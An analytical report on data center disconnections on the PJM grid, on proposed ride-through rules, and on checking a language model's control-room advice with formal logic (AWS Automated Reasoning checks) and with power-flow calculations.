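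PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated 1 September, covers computing sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. A site would have to stay connected for at least 0.25 seconds when voltage falls below 50 percent of normal, 0.5 seconds at 50 to 80 percent, 2 seconds at 80 to 90 percent, and 1 second at 110 to 120 percent. After the voltage recovers, the site would have 2 seconds to return to at least 90 percent of its earlier demand. The draft would also forbid sites to switch to backup power solely because they have counted a set number of voltage dips. A site whose equipment needs such a count would have to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds.

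These limits would have just covered the July 2024 disconnection. The longest dip lasted only about a quarter of the required time, but the number of dips, six in 82 seconds, was right at the draft's minimum. Demand could still have fluctuated. Because voltage fell below half of normal, the draft would have let the sites stop drawing power during each dip if they came back within two seconds of the recovery. In the worst case, 1,500 megawatts could have dropped off and returned six times in a minute and a half, which is still far better than losing most of it for hours. By the earlier formula, two seconds without the load would raise frequency by about 0.06 hertz on the 400 GVA system. Generators would have to absorb each drop automatically because an operator could not act in time.

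PJM filed its proposal with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) on 16 November. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026), the rules would take effect on 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of such load and forecasts up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030. It believes the rules would have lessened the effects of the July 2026 event, which seems likely, but it gives no estimate.

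Texas has moved faster. The state's utility commission approved ride-through rules on 9 July, effective from 1 August, according to the *PUCT Report* (2026) from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the state's system operator. Some older sites are exempt, but ERCOT may at times ask them to reduce demand if they cannot meet the requirements (ERCOT, 2026). A site that fails to ride through a dip faces no immediate penalty. After ERCOT requests an investigation, the site has 90 days to complete it and another 90 to write a corrective plan, Utility Dive reports, so the cause of a winter failure could remain in place until summer.

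Data center companies argue that ERCOT has no authority over retail customers, and E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* raised the possibility of lawsuits. Alan Cooper, chief executive of the energy company ON.energy, welcomes the rules. His *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (2026) treats the first sites built to the standard, which were then about to open, as proof that firm rules can protect the grid without slowing development. That can't be confirmed until the sites have been through some voltage dips. Others may still copy the Texas rule. Henry reports that a draft paper from a NERC working group recommends it as a baseline for requirements across NERC's territory.

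Binding national minimums are further off. In May NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), after finding that utilities and system operators generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. One of its seven "Essential Actions" is to identify faults that could disconnect many computing loads at once and tell balancing authorities how many megawatts they might lose. Others are to install fault recorders at data centers and set up direct communication between data centers and control rooms. Recipients had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring the actions.

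FERC's order of 16 July, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), then gave NERC until 31 December to file a first set of standards and until 1 March 2027 to file a plan for the next. NERC (2026) invited comments on three new standards, covering connection studies and modeling data, operational data and communications, and protection and disturbance monitoring. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards passed their final ballot in October and would apply to loads of 50 megawatts or more. In its May alert, NERC was working with a threshold of 20 megawatts for registering such loads. NERC has since sent the standards to FERC, but PJM's Matthew Wharton said in August that this first phase would contain no minimum ride-through requirements. PJM expects those in 2027.

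Rules on ramps are less advanced, and PJM still has to develop its own. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, proposes an industry code of practice for smoothing loads, storing energy on site and controlling ramps, with better connection terms for companies that follow it. The choice of units will matter in these rules. NERC's alert tells planners to collect each site's maximum ramp in megawatts per minute. Measured over a whole minute, a 100-megawatt drop looks the same whether it takes 50 milliseconds or the full minute, but only the faster drop is a problem for the fast controls.

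Data centers already own much of the equipment that could make their demand easier for the grid to handle. Bashir and colleagues point to batteries, fast power electronics and job schedulers, which together could adjust demand over periods from milliseconds to hours. PJM is exploring the slower end of that range with Emerald AI, which adjusts computing work to suit the grid, and with other data center customers. The sites that PJM is studying or will study include an Nvidia facility in Manassas, Virginia, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). PJM gave no results in that October account.

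In hot weather on 2 and 3 July, PJM (2026) called on customers across its whole region who are paid to cut their use, and expected reductions of about 6,113 and 5,037 megawatts. Both figures exceed the load that disconnected on 22 July, but they are estimates from the firms that organise the reductions, and meter readings may differ. These customers need 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice, so they can help with a shortage on a hot afternoon but not with a fast ramp.

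Who may order a data center to cut its power use is partly a legal question. Under Texas Senate Bill 6, large loads are expected to curtail in emergencies (Texas RE, *Large Load Update*). FERC, however, rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large loads that lack matching new generation, finding that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Companies may instead agree to cut their use in return for a faster connection, but Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, found that they and the utilities still lacked common operating guidelines. System operators raised flexible demand again in their November proposals to FERC (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

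### What would be left for operators

Ride-through rules would do more in the first seconds of a disconnection than any adviser could, so a region that had to choose should probably start with the rules. Operators would still need advice, because older sites will remain a risk for a year or more, some faults will last longer than the required ride-through times, and somebody will have to manage the recovery when load does disconnect.

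The rules also don't help with data centers' steady consumption. Demand used to be low in spring and autumn, so owners took power plants and lines out of service for maintenance then. Data centers use nearly as much power in those seasons as at any other time, which PJM's Christopher Pilong compared to "a rising sea level". On 12–14 October, with equipment out of service and temperatures up to 20 degrees above normal, conditions led to emergency procedures that Pilong said PJM would not have seen two or three years earlier. In such a week, operators have hours to find a combination of generation, maintenance and imports that doesn't overload any line, and a tool that compared the options could save them work.

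Flexible data centers would add to these decisions, because an operator would need to know which sites can reduce demand, by how much, how soon and for how long, and whether their contracts allow it. On 3 July PJM asked some customers at 11 a.m. and others in the early afternoon to cut their demand, and kept the reductions going until about 9 p.m. Suppose a line in Virginia had failed that afternoon and 3,800 megawatts of data center load had switched to backup power. The region would have had a surplus of power while thousands of megawatts of other customers' demand was still off. Letting those customers resume would have absorbed the surplus, but the data centers might have returned in half an hour, and some of the customers need two hours' notice to cut their use again. While alarms were still arriving, the operator would have had to decide whether to let the other customers resume, based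 on when the data centers would return, what the lines could carry and what the contracts permitted.

All this is an argument for better decision support, but not for neuro-symbolic AI in particular. Conventional optimisation software might do part of the work more cheaply. PJM's operators also coped well on 22 July, and PJM has not said that AI helped them. A trial would need harder cases than that one to show a benefit.

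### Choosing a task for the tool

PNNL has not published how it will choose the decisions that AWS's tools are to support. A sensible procedure would begin with time. A task qualifies only if

detection + running the tool + checking its answer + operator's decision + action < time available

If these steps take 5 seconds, 40 seconds, 15 seconds, 2 minutes and 3 minutes, the total is six minutes. That is fast enough when load returns over half an hour, but too slow for the 67 seconds between the two waves of July 2026. The estimates should come from bad days, because operators will be slowest to read advice when they most need it.

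The test team should then ask how much harm an error would do and how often to expect one. If a control room acts on a tool's advice ten times a day, and one recommendation in 500 is wrong, it will act on a wrong one about every 50 days unless someone catches the error. That may be tolerable for sorting alarms, but not for recommending which part of a city to disconnect. The operator cannot be the only safeguard, because people who trust a tool may approve its advice too readily.

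It also matters whether the operator can undo the action. An operator bringing load back in blocks can stop after the first block if voltage falls too far. An island is harder to undo, because its frequency and voltage must match the main grid's before the two can reconnect.

The last criterion is whether anyone can check the advice before acting on it. A power-flow solver can test a plan for returning load, and a logic solver can compare the plan with written procedures. An explanation of why the load dropped is much harder to verify during the event, because the settings and recordings needed to confirm it may be inside the data centers. A tool should therefore present that explanation as a hypothesis.

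The table applies these tests to five possible tasks. The entries are judgments, and a test team with better data might change some of them.

| Task | Time available | Cost of an error | Can the operator undo it? | Can anyone check the advice? | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering voltage after a first wave of disconnections | About a minute | Voltage goes too low, or more load leaves | Mostly | In advance, by simulation | Automatic control with settings people have approved |
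| Ranking alarms | Seconds to minutes | Operator overlooks a serious alarm | Yes, if the full list stays visible | Partly, against past events | AI sorts, operator can override |
| Returning load in stages | Minutes to hours | New imbalance or overloaded line | Yes, between blocks | Yes, with both kinds of solver | AI advises, operator decides |
| Choosing which customers to curtail | 30 minutes to hours | Needless or unlawful loss of service | Only for the remaining hours | Yes, if the contracts are on file | AI advises, operator decides |
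| Controlled islanding | Often seconds | Blackout in the island | Slowly | In advance, by simulation | Automatic scheme within limits people have approved |

The staged return of load looks like the best first task for a trial that includes data centers, because the operator has time to get advice, check it, and stop partway. If PJM's draft becomes binding, most sites will have to resume by themselves within two seconds, so the task will arise less often, though it will still arise when a site fails to comply. Staged return also depends on the control room being able to give the sites instructions. Enriquez-Contreras and colleagues note that factories have long told utilities about their expected demand through established channels. In May, NERC was still urging control rooms to set up such channels with data centers.

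## Checking a language model's advice with formal logic

PNNL has not named the AWS tools it will test, and AWS uses the term "neuro-symbolic AI" broadly. Byron Cook, a vice president at Amazon, says in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* that there are "quite a few ways" to combine language models with logical tools. The best-documented AWS product of this kind is Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a model's answer follows from a set of written rules. This section uses it as an example, although PNNL may be testing something else.

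AWS has at least three other approaches. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translates each step of a model's written reasoning into logic and tests whether it follows from earlier steps, source documents or common sense. On three sets of questions, 15 to 45 percent of the reasoning chains passed. Of those, 84 to 94 percent led to a right answer, while 76 to 81 percent of all the model's answers were right. Greenlight, which AWS has just released in preview, is for AI agents, systems that act by calling other software. It blocks calls that break a company's rules, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) adds that it looks for gaps and conflicts in the rules themselves. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes a tool that has found more than 800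 software bugs in 22 open source projects.

Any of these could be useful in a control room, but *From Generative to Agentic* (Wang, 2026) does not mention a logical check of the recommendations from AWS's control room "co-operator".

### From a written rule to a verdict

Take an invented rule for returning a line to service:

*The operator may close the breaker only if all crews are clear of the line and no temporary grounds remain on it. If the line tripped within the last hour, the shift supervisor must also approve.*

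Temporary grounds are cables that connect a line to earth to protect the people working on it. Automated Reasoning checks begins by having a language model turn such text into variables and logical rules. Each variable has a type and a plain-English description. This rule needs five variables:

| Variable | Type | Description |
|---|---|---|
| crewsClear | True or false | Every crew has reported that it is off the line |
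| groundsPresent | True or false | At least one temporary ground is still on the line |
| minutesSinceTrip | Whole number | Minutes since the line last tripped; convert hours to minutes |
| supervisorApproved | True or false | The shift supervisor has approved closing the breaker |
| mayClose | True or false | The procedure allows the operator to close the breaker |

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls the descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation. Without the note about converting hours, for example, a model might not translate "an hour and a half ago" correctly.

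The text then gives two rules:

1. If mayClose, then crewsClear and not groundsPresent.
2. If mayClose and minutesSinceTrip < 60, then supervisorApproved.

The service stores them in a standard logic notation, in which the second rule reads (=> (and mayClose (< minutesSinceTrip 60)) supervisorApproved).

These two rules can prove that the operator must not close the breaker, but they can never prove that closing is allowed. "Only if" introduces conditions that are necessary and leaves open whether they are enough. Somebody who knows the procedure has to settle that. If nothing else in the manual restricts closing, an engineer can add:

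3. If crewsClear and not groundsPresent, and either minutesSinceTrip ≥ 60 or supervisorApproved, then mayClose.

Experts vet the rules to catch such gaps, though AWS makes this step optional. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how the service helps them in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, AWS's paper on the method. The service flags unused variables and contradictory rules, and it uses templates to display the rules in structured English, so that no language model can introduce an error at that point. Experts can also write test questions with known answers, or have a logic solver generate test cases from the rules. Since June the service has been able to revise the rules by itself until they pass the experts' tests, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). For a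 switching procedure, an engineer would still have to read each revision, because a rule can pass every test and still differ from the one in the manual.

Once the rules are ready, the service can check answers. Suppose an operator writes that the crews are clear, the grounds are off and the line tripped an hour and a half ago, and asks whether to close the breaker. A language model answers yes. Several other language models then separately translate this exchange into premises (the facts taken as given) and a conclusion:

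premises: crewsClear = true, groundsPresent = false, minutesSinceTrip = 90

conclusion: mayClose = true

A logic solver checks whether the translations are logically equivalent, even if they are written differently. Each translation gets a confidence score, the share of models whose translations support it. By default, all three models must agree.

The solver then searches for values that satisfy the rules and the premises while making the conclusion false. Here it finds none, because rule 3 forces mayClose to be true, so the verdict is "valid". Other facts lead to other verdicts, even if the model's answer is always that the operator may close the breaker:

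| Verdict | Meaning | Facts in the operator's question |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion must be true | Crews clear, no grounds, tripped 90 minutes ago |
| Invalid | The conclusion must be false | Crews clear, no grounds, tripped 20 minutes ago, supervisor has refused |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | Crews clear, no grounds, tripped 20 minutes ago |
| Impossible | The facts contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other | The procedure already allows closing, and a crew is still on the line |
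| Ambiguous | The translations disagree | "The line is clear", tripped 90 minutes ago |

In the ambiguous case, one model may take "clear" to mean that the crews have left, while another may take it to mean that the grounds are off as well. Other verdicts cover text that is too complex or that the models cannot translate. An answer with several claims gets the worst verdict that any of them receives.

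"Satisfiable" may be the most useful verdict for an operator. The solver returns it with two scenarios, one in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false. In this example, the scenarios differ in the value of supervisorApproved, so the operator knows to call the supervisor.

A person could check this rule by eye. A solver is more useful when rules interact, as in An and colleagues' example of a park that charges $50, or 75 percent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits at 60 cents each and use them as dollars for up to half the price, but the senior discount then drops to 25 percent. Tax adds 10 percent. The question is whether a senior with $35.40 can get in during the low season. Without credits the total is $35.75, and two Claude models from Anthropic accepted the answer "no", one of them after stating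 that credits would not help. The solver found that spending $9 on credits lowers the total, including the credits, to about $35.34. Contracts for reducing data centers' demand could easily contain provisions that interact like this.

### How well it did in AWS's test

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-answer pairs about written policies, using rules that no expert had vetted. They took 377 right answers from an existing dataset and added 186 that the service should not approve. They made most of the 186 by altering right answers, for example by removing a condition or reversing the claim. Because language models do not always give the same output, they ran each pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

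With all three translations required to agree, the service approved 169 of the 1,131 right answers and 10 of the 558 wrong ones. Its recall, the share of right answers approved, was therefore 14.9 percent. AWS's main measure is soundness, which is one minus the share of all decisions in which a wrong answer was approved:

soundness = 1 − 10 / 1,689 = 99.4 percent

Soundness differs from the chance that an approved answer is right, which was 94.4 percent in this test because ten of the 179 approved answers were wrong. A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100 percent. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall. They chose soundness because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often a wrong approval will occur. An operator looking at one approved recommendation needs to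 know the chance that it is right.

The paper compares the service with other methods on the same questions:

| Method | Soundness | Recall | Wrong answers approved | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 1.8% | 42.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, two of three agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 2.5% | 43.5% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 4.8% | 50.2% |
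| LINC, an earlier neuro-symbolic method | 99.9% | 6.6% | 0.2% | 37.4% |
| Language model as judge, three votes agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 5.4% | 52.9% |
| One language model as judge, with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 55.0% | 8.8% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for consistency among a model's answers | 93.0% | 86.3% | 21.1% | 83.8% |

Only LINC and the two versions of AWS's service that compare translations reached AWS's target of 99 percent soundness. LINC failed to produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases, compared with 5 for the version of AWS's service that requires all three translations to agree. But the methods that missed the target approved far more of the right answers. Much of the difference seems to come from how cautious each method is, and the table does not show how a language model judge would do if it were as cautious as AWS's service. Approving every answer would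 have given an overall accuracy of 67 percent, because two-thirds of the answers were right.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs", a figure Cook repeated to Werner. In the paper, the service recognised about one in seven correct responses, though most readers would take AWS's claim to mean that it recognises nearly all of them. The only result near 99 percent is soundness, which is a different measure. AWS may have had another test in mind, but the announcement does not mention one.

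Vetting the rules helped in a smaller study of the airline Ryanair's refund policy, which tested 62 answers, 44 right and 18 wrong. With unvetted rules, the service approved 11 right answers and 2 wrong ones. After several person-hours of vetting, it approved 20 right answers and no wrong ones, which raised recall from 25 to 45.5 percent and soundness from 96.8 to 100 percent. With only 18 wrong answers in the test, a checker that approves one wrong answer in ten would still score 100 percent soundness about 15 percent of the time. The experts had also held out only about a third of the items during vetting.

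They found a kind of problem that also appears in operating manuals. The policy says early on that passengers who did not take a flight that operated get no refund, and much later it lists exceptions. The service had turned both passages into strict rules, so a passenger whom the airline had refused to board was both entitled and not entitled to a refund, and the verdict was "impossible". The policy also left unclear whether passengers who travel after a five-hour delay can still claim. Software cannot resolve such questions, because the airline has to decide what it meant. Cook told Werner that getting groups of people to agree on rules is one of the field's biggest challenges, even within Amazon.

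### One thousand pieces of advice

Suppose a language model gives a control room 1,000 pieces of advice, 900 of them correct, and the service performs as it did in the main test.

| | Right advice | Wrong advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | about 134 | about 2 | 136 |
| Left undecided or rejected | about 766 | about 98 | 864 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

About 1.3 percent of the approved advice would be wrong, compared with 10 percent of all the advice. If the service checked ten pieces of advice a day, it would approve a wrong one roughly every eight weeks.

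About 11 percent of the withheld advice would be wrong, hardly more than before the check, so an operator could infer almost nothing from the absence of approval. Rejecting all withheld advice would mean losing 766 good recommendations to avoid 98 bad ones, and an operator who ignored the verdict would gain nothing from the check. The specific verdict might help, since "invalid" should be a stronger warning than "ambiguous", but the main test groups together every verdict except "valid". A better language model makes this problem worse. If 990 of the 1,000 pieces of advice were right, the service would still withhold about 842 of those 990.

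A single language model with extended reasoning, used as a judge, would approve about 495 right recommendations and 9 wrong ones. That is probably better for ranking alarms, but the seven extra errors would be unacceptable if each could put a crew on a live line.

Results on the grid could be better or worse. Switching procedures are often more explicit than refund policies, and engineers would presumably vet them. But operators write under pressure, using abbreviations and equipment numbers. An and colleagues also warn that their altered answers may not resemble the errors language models make. PNNL would need to measure these rates on its own procedures, with enough cases to detect rare errors.

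### What to do with the withheld advice

In response to the low recall, AWS argues that a withheld answer is not a failure, because the language model can revise it using the solver's feedback or a person can take over. An and colleagues tested revision on vetted policies from six businesses. Three rounds raised the share of valid answers from 9 percent to 46 percent. Revision worked best on answers that were invalid (83 percent became valid within five rounds) or satisfiable (69 percent), where the feedback identifies a broken rule or a missing condition. It worked on only a quarter of the ambiguous answers and none of the impossible ones.

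This is a real improvement, but the service itself measured it, and each revision gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. On the original dataset, with unvetted rules, up to ten rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers only from 10.5 to 23.6 percent. When An and colleagues had two other checkers assess the revised answers, soundness was 89.9 and 93.9 percent. Those checkers also reject many right answers, so the true figure may be higher, but the paper does not show that soundness stays above 99 percent after repeated revision.

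Revision also takes time. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so an initial check and three more after revisions would take 20 to 60 seconds, plus the time to rewrite the answer. The staged return of load would allow time for this.

The other remedy is to pass the answer to a person. An airline's chatbot can hand a difficult question to an employee who is waiting for one, but in a control room that person is the operator, whose workload the tool is supposed to reduce.

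### What a valid verdict does not cover

A "valid" verdict applies only to what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the verdict may be "valid". The switching rule has the same weakness. Advice to close the breaker "because the neighbouring line can carry the extra power" could pass, since none of the five variables concerns the neighbouring line. The service lists the parts of a text that it could not translate, and a control room display would have to show that list beside the verdict. Adding a variable for the neighbouring line would help little, because the service may time out on non-linear arithmetic, which power flow calculations require.

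The service also does not check whether the premises are true. If the operator's message says that the crews are clear and one crew is not, the advice to close the breaker still follows logically. AWS warns that the service checks whatever text it receives, including text that an attacker has manipulated, and recommends separate filters against such attacks. This is a serious gap given EVE@PNNL's focus on security. Filters for malicious text would not necessarily catch a false but ordinary-looking report about a crew.

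A faulty rule does more damage than a faulty answer because it affects every later check. AWS's documentation describes how a careless statement can make a condition always true. If an engineer entered crewsClear as a fact rather than a condition, the system would treat every line as free of crews and return "impossible" whenever someone reported otherwise. Operating manuals contain many numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions, which An and colleagues say are hard to translate into logic without human vetting.

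A long manual can produce more variables and rules than an engineer could review in an afternoon. In one trial, the service turned a 274-page document into 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. More variables also make each check slower, and AWS advises customers to limit each set of rules to one subject. A trial could follow this advice by starting with a single procedure, such as the one for returning load in stages.

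Automated Reasoning checks detects problems but does not block answers. It returns a verdict, and the customer's own software then shows the answer, revises it or holds it back. If PNNL used the service, somebody would have to decide whether operators see advice that is merely satisfiable, and what to tell them about it.

### Errors in the translation

The solver's reasoning is mathematically sound, but it starts from a translation that language models produce and can get wrong. Two 2026 studies with AWS co-authors examine how such errors get through.

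Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, show that a wrong translation can produce the expected verdict. Suppose rules 2 and 3 of the switching procedure both had the time comparison backwards, so that they required the supervisor's approval for old trips instead of recent ones. An engineer tests them with a line that tripped 90 minutes ago and a supervisor who has approved. The verdict is "valid", as it should be, because the approval satisfies either version. The faulty rules pass, and later they let an operator close a breaker 20 minutes after a trip without asking anyone. (If only one of the two rules were backwards, they would contradict each other in some cases, and an "impossible" verdict could expose the error.)

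Singh and colleagues collected 950 translations by language models, of which 260 gave the expected verdict but did not match the reference translation. They then measured how often different methods ranked a faithful translation above an unfaithful one. Because of how they set up the comparison, the verdict alone did no better than chance. Agreement among five repeated translations gave the right order about 86 percent of the time, and a language model they trained for this did so about 96 percent of the time. However, the trained model was better at matching the reference than at judging what a text means. On a set of contested cases, it agreed less with a panel of language models about the intended meaning than an ordinary language model judge did.

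More capable models make fewer such errors, but they still make some. When Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, wrote logic for a solver in the same study, the share of correct final answers ranged from 68 to 99 percent across nine reasoning benchmarks. Adding the trained checker raised the overall share by 2.6 percentage points.

Majority votes can also select an unsafe translation, meaning one that allows something the rule was supposed to forbid. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, found this problem when they had a language model translate each of 64 of AWS's own safety rules for cloud computing several times. For 44 rules all the translations were logically equivalent, but for the other 20 they conflicted, and in 5 of those the most common translation was unsafe. One rule required logging for all "methods" (the operations that a web service offers). Four of the ten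 translations accepted a service with no methods, while three required at least one method with logging. The looser version was the most common, but AWS treats a service without logging as a violation.

Acar and Goldweber instead arrange the translations from strict to loose. Starting with the strictest, a language model judges whether the original rule permits what the next translation would additionally allow. If there is any doubt, the stricter version stays. This method chose no unsafe translation in the 20 disputed cases, though 2 of its choices were stricter than necessary. In a further 152 rules, the researchers confirmed 3 unsafe choices, but there may have been more because they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged.

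The method suits rules that protect crews, where a few minutes' delay from an unnecessary refusal is better than an unsafe approval that could kill someone. It suits restoration after a blackout less well, because every unnecessary refusal keeps customers without power for longer.

By default, Automated Reasoning checks requires all three translations of an answer to agree, rather than a simple majority. But that safeguard covers only the answers. According to An and colleagues, one language model translates each passage of the rules, and the vetting afterwards has to catch its mistakes. If PNNL's engineers have limited time for checking translations, they should probably spend it on the rules.

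They could also avoid some translation. A control room already holds many of the relevant facts as data, such as the position of each breaker and the time of the last trip. Software could pass these directly to the solver instead of having a language model extract them from an operator's message. The adviser could propose its action as a structured command, such as "close breaker 12", in addition to explaining it in prose. Language models would then translate only the written rules, before the event, when engineers have time to correct the translations.

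## Checking advice against the physics of the grid

Advice about returning load can satisfy every written rule and still lead operators to overload a line. Procedures don't list what each line will carry at every level of demand, so somebody has to calculate it.

### The power-flow equation

Engineers call a place where lines, generators or customers connect a bus. In a grid that runs on alternating current (AC), the voltage at every bus rises and falls 60 times a second, and power moves along a line mainly because this wave runs slightly ahead at one end. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, a tutorial, give the AC power-flow equations for a whole network. For a single line they reduce to

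P = Sbase × [r × (V1² − V1 × V2 × cos δ) + x × V1 × V2 × sin δ] / (r² + x²)

P is the power, in megawatts, entering the line at bus 1. V1 and V2 are the voltages at the two ends, as fractions of the normal voltage, and δ is the angle by which the voltage wave at bus 1 leads the one at bus 2. The resistance r turns some of the power into heat. The reactance x measures how strongly the line's magnetic field opposes the alternating current. Engineers state r and x relative to a base power, Sbase, often 100 MVA.

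On high-voltage lines r is usually much smaller than x, voltages stay close to normal, and δ is small. Setting r to zero and both voltages to 1, and replacing sin δ with δ itself (in radians), leaves

P = Sbase × δ / x

Engineers call this linear version "DC power flow" because it looks like the formula for direct current, although the grid runs on AC. It is quick to solve, and *N-1 Security constrained Hosting Capacity Assessment for Ultra Large-scale Data Center* (2026) uses it to calculate how large a data center a grid can serve.

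The linear version ignores losses, so it treats all the power that enters a line as coming out at the other end. It also assumes normal voltage everywhere, so it can't detect low voltage. And it leaves out reactive power, which flows back and forth between generators and the magnetic fields of lines and transformers without doing any work. Reactive power helps hold voltage up, but it also uses some of a line's capacity. A line that carries 240 megawatts of ordinary power and 100 megavars of reactive power has a total load of √(240² + 100²), or 260 MVA. If its limit is 250 MVA, the line is overloaded, but the linear version counts only the 240 megawatts and shows it as within the limit.

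### Three lines and a data center

Three equal lines connect buses 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle. Each line can carry 250 megawatts. A generator at bus 1 feeds a 300-megawatt data center at bus 3, and nothing else is connected.

Power can flow from bus 1 to bus 3 directly or through bus 2. Let x be 0.06 for each line and Sbase 100 MVA. If the wave at bus 1 leads the wave at bus 3 by 0.12 radians (about 7 degrees), the direct line carries 100 × 0.12 / 0.06 = 200 megawatts. The two lines through bus 2 split that angle equally, so each gets 0.06 radians and carries 100 megawatts. The total is 300 megawatts, and every line is within its limit.

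N-1 security also requires a check of what happens when a line fails. In the linear version,

new flow on a line = old flow + L × old flow on the failed line

where L is the share of the failed line's power that moves to the line in question. L depends only on the network, so a program can calculate it once and then check thousands of outages by multiplication. In the triangle, everything from the direct line has to move to the other path, so L is 1 and the new flow is 100 + 200 = 300 megawatts. That is 50 more than the lines can carry. The advice "this load is secure" is therefore false until demand falls by 50 megawatts or the control room finds another source.

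The source also has to be in the right place. Suppose the operator starts a 50-megawatt generator at bus 2 and reduces the one at bus 1 to 250 megawatts. If the direct line fails, the line from bus 2 to bus 3 still has to carry all 300 megawatts. Starting a generator at bus 3 instead would solve the problem. A language model that recommended "50 megawatts of extra generation nearby" could therefore leave the line overloaded, even though the amount would be right.

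*N-1 Security constrained Hosting Capacity Assessment* holds generation and the data center's schedule fixed in each outage, so demand has to be low enough beforehand. For the triangle, this means holding back 50 megawatts all the time because of a failure that may be rare. The alternative is to cut demand after the failure. Because lines take time to heat up, operators can often accept a higher emergency limit for some minutes, but security then depends on the data center doing what the control room asks.

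The AC equation gives a stricter answer than the linear one. This example assumes that bus 1 stays at normal voltage, the lines have no resistance, and the data center draws no reactive power. With the direct line out and demand down to 250 megawatts, the linear check approves the load. But the AC calculation puts the data center's voltage at 0.949 of normal, just under a common lower limit of 0.95. The same power needs more current at a lower voltage, so both remaining lines carry about 5 percent more current than their rating allows. Demand has to fall to about 238 megawatts to bring the current within that rating.

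If the data center returned in 50-megawatt blocks, the linear check would allow five and the AC check four. Capacitor banks near the data center could recover most of the difference, but they would also raise the voltage if the data center suddenly disconnected, as happened in Virginia.

### What each kind of solver can check

A logic solver can handle the linear version. An engineer could write one rule that the flow after the outage equals the demand, and another that the load is secure only if this flow is at most 250. Given a demand of 300, the solver would prove that the load is not secure.

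The AC power-flow equations multiply voltages together and contain sines and cosines. AWS's service may time out on this kind of non-linear arithmetic, so AC checks need a power-flow solver or a simulator.

| Claim about the triangle | Tool that can test it |
|---|---|
| The supervisor has approved the return of load, as the procedure requires | Logic solver |
| In the linear version, no line exceeds 250 megawatts after any single outage | Logic solver or linear power-flow solver |
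| Voltage and current stay within limits after any single outage | AC power-flow solver |
| The data center stays connected when the direct line short-circuits | Dynamic simulator, with a model of the site's protection |

Even for linear checks, a logic service would be an odd choice on a real grid. One standard test grid with 118 buses has 186 lines and transformers. Checking the loss of each one means checking the flows on the other 185, or about 34,000 limits in all. Power-flow programs do this routinely. It would be simpler to have such a program find the highest loading after any single outage and pass that number to the logic solver as a fact. A written rule could then let the operator return a block of load only if the number is at most 100 percent.

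An AC solver guesses the voltage and angle at every bus, calculates the flows, and compares the power entering and leaving each bus. It then adjusts the guesses and repeats until the mismatch is negligible. Sometimes it never reaches a solution. The grid may have no workable state under those conditions, as in a voltage collapse, or the first guess may have been poor. Software that uses the solver must not report this failure as a finding of no violations.

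### Language models that call a solver

Language models are bad at doing these calculations themselves. Rojas and colleagues gave three models the data for standard test grids. They randomly changed the loads and generator settings so that the models could not recall published answers. The table shows how many megawatts the models' reported line flows were off by, on average.

| Test grid | Claude Opus 4.7 alone | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.5 alone | Any of them with a solver |
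|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 5.2 | 2.3 | 3.1 | under 0.003 |
| 30 buses | 10.9 | 7.3 | 6.4 | under 0.003 |
| 57 buses | 31.1 | 31.8 | 40.6 | under 0.003 |
| 118 buses | 67.8 | 53.7 | 98.8 | under 0.003 |

In the triangle, an error of 50 megawatts is enough to confuse a secure load with an insecure one. Rojas and colleagues point out that the last column is unsurprising, because the solver did the arithmetic. The column shows that the models called the solver properly and copied its numbers correctly.

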